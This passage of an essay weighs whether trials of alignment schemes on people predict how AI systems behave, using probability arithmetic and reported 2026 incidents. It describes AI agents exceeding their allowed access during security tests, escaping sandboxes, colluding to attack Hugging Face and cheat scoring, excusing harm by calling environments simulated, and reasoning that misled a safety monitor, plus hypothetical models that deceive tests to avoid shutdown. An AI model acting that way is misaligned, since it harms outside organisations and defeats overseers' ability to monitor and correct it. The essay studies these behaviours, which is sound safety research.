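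People who excuse a failed trial also make a claim that others can check. Someone who began with an e of 10%, saw 15 honest people in each group and still believes in the oath must be more than 99% sure that something went wrong. The researchers could test that claim by checking how long the oath stayed on the screen or asking people what they had promised.

Debate researchers have tested two such excuses. Debate had failed to help people answer questions about a story, and this may have been because the debaters couldn't reply to each other. Parrish and colleagues added replies and found that they made no difference. Another possible reason was that the judges could read the story themselves. When Michael and colleagues removed that access, debate did better. The second excuse may well have been correct, although the baseline had also changed.

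### Retraining and mind-reading

The excuse about retraining is a natural reply to Alexander. Beating a slave doesn't remove his wish to be free, but training an AI changes the network itself and might remove the wish. Alexander answers that nobody knows in detail what such training does. A child punished for stealing cookies may come to fear cookies, learn not to get caught, or accept that stealing is wrong. In all three cases, the child stops stealing in front of his parents. Alexander thinks training may affect AI in any of these ways, and that rewarding a system for high scores while punishing it for cheating only when it is caught pushes it towards not getting caught. As evidence, he cites a 2026 incident in which AI agents worked together to cheat on a test.

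This argument makes the excuse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Alexander himself acknowledges that training might produce lasting virtue, and mentions that a few slaves died defending their masters even in revolts that succeeded.

Selective breeding may be a better human counterpart to retraining than beating. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, has suggested that people bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of these friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond current human levels. So retraining may pass an imagined human trial that punishment fails. But breeders would start with people who already had some kindness to select for, so this success might be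 a false pass of the kind that Alexander's story rules out.

Decker suggests having AI systems inspect one another and can't see why people expect this to fail. He notes that dictatorships can last, and asks how much longer one could last with access to its citizens' inner motives. Alexander's demons can't read minds, so the story leaves out what may be the most important part of the scheme. At one point the captive does tell his captors what he is thinking, but the scholar's response teaches him to keep such thoughts to himself. Access to an agent's motives is useful only if the overseers respond better than the scholar did, and their response can be tested in a trial on people.

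Anyone who excuses the failure because nobody designed the scheme for humans is setting e at 100%. Decker could say that AI is like an aeroplane and unlike a slave, and then the story would be no evidence against him. But he would need other evidence that AI's aims won't conflict with ours. He would also have to give up his remark about dictatorships, since the people living under them are human too.

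### Weighing an imagined failure

Nobody has run Alexander's trial, so the evidence is a reader's judgement that the captive would revolt. Its strength depends on how often such judgements are wrong. Suppose readers would predict a revolt for 95% of the captives who would revolt and 30% of those who would stay loyal. A prediction of revolt then multiplies the odds of loyalty by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, which lowers a 50% probability of loyalty to 24%. If readers wrongly predicted a revolt for only 5% of loyal captives, the probability would fall to 5%. Asking a thousand readers wouldn't help much, because they would all be reacting to the same story.

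People may predict bad behaviour too readily, as most of the public did when they guessed how money would affect the return of lost wallets. But they were guessing how strangers would respond to a small temptation, while Alexander asks readers what they would do themselves with their freedom at stake. It is harder to believe that most readers would get that wrong.

Real trials also give some support to the idea that obedience depends on the overseer's power. Milgram's subjects obeyed far less often when the experimenter left the room, and Danish taxpayers evaded tax mostly where the tax authority had no independent figures. These results make a revolt more believable, but they don't show how likely it is, because none of these people were captives.

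Alexander also chose details that make a revolt likely. His demons are cruel and foolish, and they offer their captive nothing for his work. If they paid him well and let him go home at weekends, many readers would be less sure of the outcome. The story is therefore better evidence against relying on punishment than against every method of correcting problems as they arise.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the scheme's supporters claim. If they claim that it works on every intelligent agent, one possible captive who would revolt refutes them, whether or not most captives would. If they claim only that it will work on the AI systems companies build, the captive counts against their claim only to the extent that those systems resemble him.

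## Does a result on people carry over to AI?

Anyone who uses a human trial to predict how an AI will behave has to carry over two numbers, the base rate of good behaviour and the share of would-be defectors whom the scheme converts. Either or both may be different for an AI.

Suppose 80% of people behave well in some task without a scheme and 88% behave well with it, so the scheme converts 40% of those who would otherwise behave badly. The table shows how it would do with four imaginary AI systems. Two respond to it as people do, and the other two don't respond to it at all.

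| Subjects | Behave well without the scheme | Converted share | Behave well with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% | 88% |
| Badly behaved AI that responds | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Badly behaved AI that doesn't respond | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Well-behaved AI that responds | 99% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Well-behaved AI that doesn't respond | 99% | 0% | 99% |

The human success rate of 88% is a bad guide to all four AIs. It is most misleading for the one in the last row, which does better than the people even though the scheme has no effect on it. A developer who compared only success rates would think the scheme worked better on AI than on people. The human gain of eight percentage points doesn't carry over either, since an AI that already behaves well 99% of the time can gain only one point.

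The converted share has a better chance of carrying over, because it means the same thing at any base rate. But whether it does depends on how the scheme works. An oath may work on people because they hate to break their word, and a warning that somebody will check on them may work because they fear disgrace. If an AI has nothing like these feelings, the converted share could be zero.

Developers could find out quickly whether the result carries over to a badly behaved AI, but only slowly for a well-behaved one. For example, they might know exactly how often the AI behaves well without the scheme (the base rate) and want to tell whether the scheme fixes 40% of the runs that would otherwise go badly (the converted share) or none of them. If the base rate is 20%, the expected weight of evidence reaches a factor of ten after about nine runs. If the base rate is 99%, this takes about 2,400 runs.

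### A ceiling on the evidence

A human trial is evidence about an AI only if schemes that work on one tend to work on the other. Suppose that 80% of the schemes that work on a certain AI would also work on people, and that 40% of the schemes that do nothing to the AI would work on people anyway. If L is the likelihood ratio from the human trial for "the scheme works on people", the ratio for "the scheme works on the AI" is

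(0.8 × L + 0.2) / (0.4 × L + 0.6)

This ratio can't exceed 0.8/0.4, or 2, however large L becomes. A human trial with L = 61 gives a ratio of 1.96 for the AI, which raises a 10% prior chance that the scheme works on the AI to about 18%. A decisive failure on people gives a ratio of about 1/3, which lowers that 10% chance to 3.6%.

For a scheme that is supposed to work on every agent, the 0.8 becomes 1. A decisive failure on people then refutes the claim, as Worley argued, but a success still can't give a ratio above 2.5. If schemes that work on the AI are no more likely than others to work on people, the ratio is 1 whatever the result, and the human trial is irrelevant. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The trial's value as evidence depends on how far apart they are, and that depends on how much people and AI systems have in common.

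### Why a result might carry over

Some alignment researchers argue that people are the best available evidence on how a mind comes to care about anything. Some people value diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how they came to, whereas nobody knows whether a given abstract design for a machine that values diamonds could work. These researchers want to find out how people acquire values during their lives and whether developers can adapt that process for AI. The process might also work in systems more capable than people, just as the principles that keep birds in the air apply to aircraft that carry far more than any bird can.

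One objection is that people treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat weaker creatures, such as farm animals, much worse. Defenders of the argument reply that parents care about their children and vegans care about animals, so people can value something much weaker than themselves. They want to know why some people come to do so and others don't.

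That is a good reason to study people, but it supports human trials less than it might seem to. Researchers who make this argument want to find a mechanism, not to infer that what works on people will work on a somewhat cleverer machine. Counting honest exam papers doesn't show why an honour code worked. A trial would be more useful for finding the mechanism if it varied the parts of a scheme separately, for example by having some students sign the code and others only read it.

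The way developers build language models is a more direct reason to expect some carry-over. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote an essay on how human-like safe AI motives need to be, points out that developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing. The model therefore has to learn early what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". By contrast, people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not use that concept to make them want to spread their genes. A model trained on human writing would at least understand an oath. It could understand honesty without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

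### Why it might not

Researchers find it hard to predict an AI's behavior even from tests on the AI itself. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why apparent success may mislead them.

He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had led an unusually sophisticated doping programme. If an AI appears to deceive people less often after a change in its training, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it.

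The King Lear problem is named after Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to two flattering daughters. They show their contempt once he has given up the throne and no longer decides their fate. Similarly, an AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might behave well in every test and stop when humans could no longer control it. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators can test a car on the road, but nobody should test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

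Researchers can reduce the Armstrong problem by observing people who don't know they are in a trial, as the lost-wallet experiment did. They can do much less about the King Lear problem, because a student who cheats in an honesty experiment gains a few dollars but no power over the experimenter.

Karnofsky's "lab mice" problem used to be a good argument for testing alignment schemes on people. When he wrote, people could already deceive and conspire, but AI systems weren't advanced enough to show the behaviour that worried him most, such as manipulating humans. Studying those systems was like studying human medicine using only mice. AI systems are now capable enough that researchers can often study such behaviour in them directly.

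He also describes a "first contact" problem, which arises once AI becomes vastly more capable than humans. As far as anyone knows, nothing that capable has ever existed, so neither people nor current AI systems closely resemble such an AI.

Carlsmith also considers a more basic difference between people and AI, that AI motives may be alien. He finds it plausible that current training methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. He got a creepy sense of an alien mind from some of the reasoning by AI models that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published from their work on scheming. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such drives would lead a superintelligent AI to create a world that humans would find worthless.

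Carlsmith replies that this argument applies mainly to an AI that pursues its own vision of the future as hard as it can. He would rather developers build AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI could still be safe if the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can recognise cats in unfamiliar pictures even though they make some mistakes that no human would make.

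If Carlsmith is right, an AI could be safe without having human motives, but a human trial would be poor evidence that it was safe. He accepts that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. An oath that works on people by appealing to honesty might also work on an AI that cares about schmonesty, which is similar to honesty but not the same. It might work in every test that resembles the AI's training and still fail in the unusual case that developers were worried about.

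### How often AI systems behave well

A human base rate cannot stand in for an AI's, because AI systems differ so much from one another. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find secret information in a fictional setting and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

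Anthropic had found three of these incidents that July, involving six runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found no such incident in the other 99.996% of runs, but in a great many of those the model presumably had little reason to leave the exercise.

To measure behaviour under temptation, Anthropic built simulated tasks that a model couldn't complete without breaking the rules. One was a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Another required the model to get past the limits of its "sandbox", the closed environment it was working in. A third imitated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table shows how often several models behaved well, which meant taking no severely harmful action in the first task, not trying to leave the sandbox in the second, and not attacking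 the imitation Hugging Face in the third. All the models had already been through Anthropic's usual training, so these are base rates for any further scheme.

| Model | Security exercise | Sandbox | Imitation Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18% | 41% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 85% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

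The rates for AI models vary at least as widely as those for people. Mythos 5 has a base rate of 18%, 41% or 100%, depending on the task, and Sonnet 4.6 does better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise but worse in the sandbox. Anthropic warns that its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates of harm are probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

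The real attack on Hugging Face, in July 2026, gives a similarly wide range of rates. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents security exercises, some of them impossible, and had intended to keep the agents apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

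More than 90% of all the agents stayed out of the attack. About 42% of those that used the message board stayed out, as did fewer than 10% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board, so the last figure is the best guide to what an agent would do once it had other agents around it and an opportunity to attack.

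Those 533 agents were not 533 independent subjects, however, because they were copies of a few models and read one another's messages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a single internal research model. Hundreds of copies of one model may all give in to the same temptation, because they lack the differences in character found among sixty students in a trial.

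METR found that the agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat the scoring system, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Obedience doesn't explain the attack. METR found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their tasks, and OpenAI describes the models' actions as contrary to the goals of their assigned tasks, although it had also reduced their usual safeguards. METR had only six days to investigate and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so some of the detail may be wrong.

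These motives are fairly familiar. Before the incident, Carlsmith had observed that when AI systems misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. Loyalty to peers also has a parallel in the honesty experiments, where an oath seemed to work less well on people who felt committed to a partner who would gain from their lies. A trial that tested people or AI agents one at a time would miss the effect of such loyalty.

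### Trials run on AI systems

Researchers can now test many schemes on AI directly. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic reran the model from points near its harmful actions, with and without a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
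|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |

Since the model never stopped without the reminder, these percentages are also the converted shares. The base rate is zero partly because of how the starting points were chosen, as if a researcher had recruited only people who were already committing a crime.

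The effect of an honesty oath also fades, as it did in the megastudy when people swore before the sorting task. Perhaps overseers of both people and AI should put reminders as close as possible to the temptation. But the causes may differ. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may have little to do with why people forget an oath.

A reminder's effect also depends on whether it addresses the right mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it acknowledged was real, because it assumed that the exercise covered the company. When Anthropic replayed this incident, the model engaged with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a genuine business barely changed this rate, lowering it to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases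 the model only read from the system. A forceful prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The converted shares were therefore about 3%, 67% and 100%.

Researchers can also replay an AI from the same moment many times, with and without the scheme, and look for moments when the scheme makes things worse. This comparison is impossible with people, who can't sit the same exam both with and without an honour code.

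Anthropic also ran something close to a controlled trial of a training method. The method gives a model tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards it only for accepting failure. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5, trained it with more of these exercises, and compared the result with the released Mythos 5. A grader scored how far the models bent their reasoning to justify what they were doing, from 1 (best) to 10, across 12 simulated scenarios. The average score was 5.2 for the partly trained version, 2.8 for the version trained with more exercises, and 4.1 for the released model.

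The exercises account for an estimated 1.3 points of the fall from 5.2 to 2.8, since the released model improved by 1.1 points without them. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit them with the whole fall. This estimate is uncertain because there was only one model in each arm and training runs vary. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out. When it made the decision, its tests had shown only a small difference, and employees found the version without them much more usable.

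The imitation of the Hugging Face attack included a useful check on assay sensitivity, the test's ability to detect bad behavior. No production model attacked, but that alone might have meant only that the task couldn't elicit an attack from any model. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. This version attacked in 38% of runs, so the test could detect at least one badly behaved model. An equivalent check in a human trial would mean training people to cheat.

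### Models that think they are being tested

Karnofsky expects AI safety research to become more like social science, where it can be hard to study people who know they are being studied. An AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, either to deceive its overseers or to please them, as people often try to please experimenters.

In Anthropic's security exercise, though, the belief seemed to make models behave worse. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs, Mythos 5 seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The students who threw "acid" in the hypnosis experiment had likewise assumed nobody would get hurt. They were right, as were the models in Anthropic's simulations, but Mythos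 5 was wrong in the real incident.

A test can therefore give a base rate that is too high, if the AI behaves better than usual, or too low, if it thinks nothing it does can hurt anyone. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by pushing the AI's belief in each direction and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. De Quidt and colleagues did this with people by exaggerating the hints about what the researchers expected.

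Anthropic's replays used the same approach, and the results differed between models. An internal research model had broken into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When replayed from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated.

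Whether the environment seemed real usually made very little difference to what Mythos 5 did. At one point in the incident, added evidence that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with out-of-scope actions about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

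Mythos 5's belief may have been partly an excuse. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. People may do something similar in the mind game when they "remember" the number that happens to win. Mythos 5's internal activity also weakly suggested that the model was less sure than it claimed, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own.

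Overseers can read an AI's reasoning, which should be a great advantage over human trials, but that reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

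### When people are still worth testing

Once developers have measured a scheme's converted share on a particular AI, in the situation they care about, a human trial adds almost nothing to what they know about how that AI will respond. It is still useful for testing any part of the scheme that people will carry out. If debate will use human judges, for example, the result of a trial with human judges doesn't have to carry over from people to AI. The same is true of results on how overseers react to a warning. Researchers could show people records of an AI's behaviour, some with a plausible excuse attached, and count how often the excuse persuades them to let the AI continue.

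Trials on people may also help developers predict how a scheme will work on a future AI that nobody can test yet. Success on two very different kinds of mind is better evidence that a scheme is general than success on two similar ones. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of being general, meaning that it works on every kind of agent, and a 30% chance of working on any particular kind if it isn't. A conclusive success on a current AI then raises the chance that the scheme is general from 10% to 27%.

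If the scheme then also works on people, the chance that it is general rises from 27% to 55%, assuming that a scheme that isn't general succeeds or fails independently on each kind of mind. Success on a second AI from the same developer would be much weaker evidence. It would raise the chance only from 27% to 29% if a scheme that worked on one of the developer's models by luck had a 90% chance of working on the next. A very different AI might be as good a test as people, provided its developer hadn't trained it on the same human writing by much the same methods.
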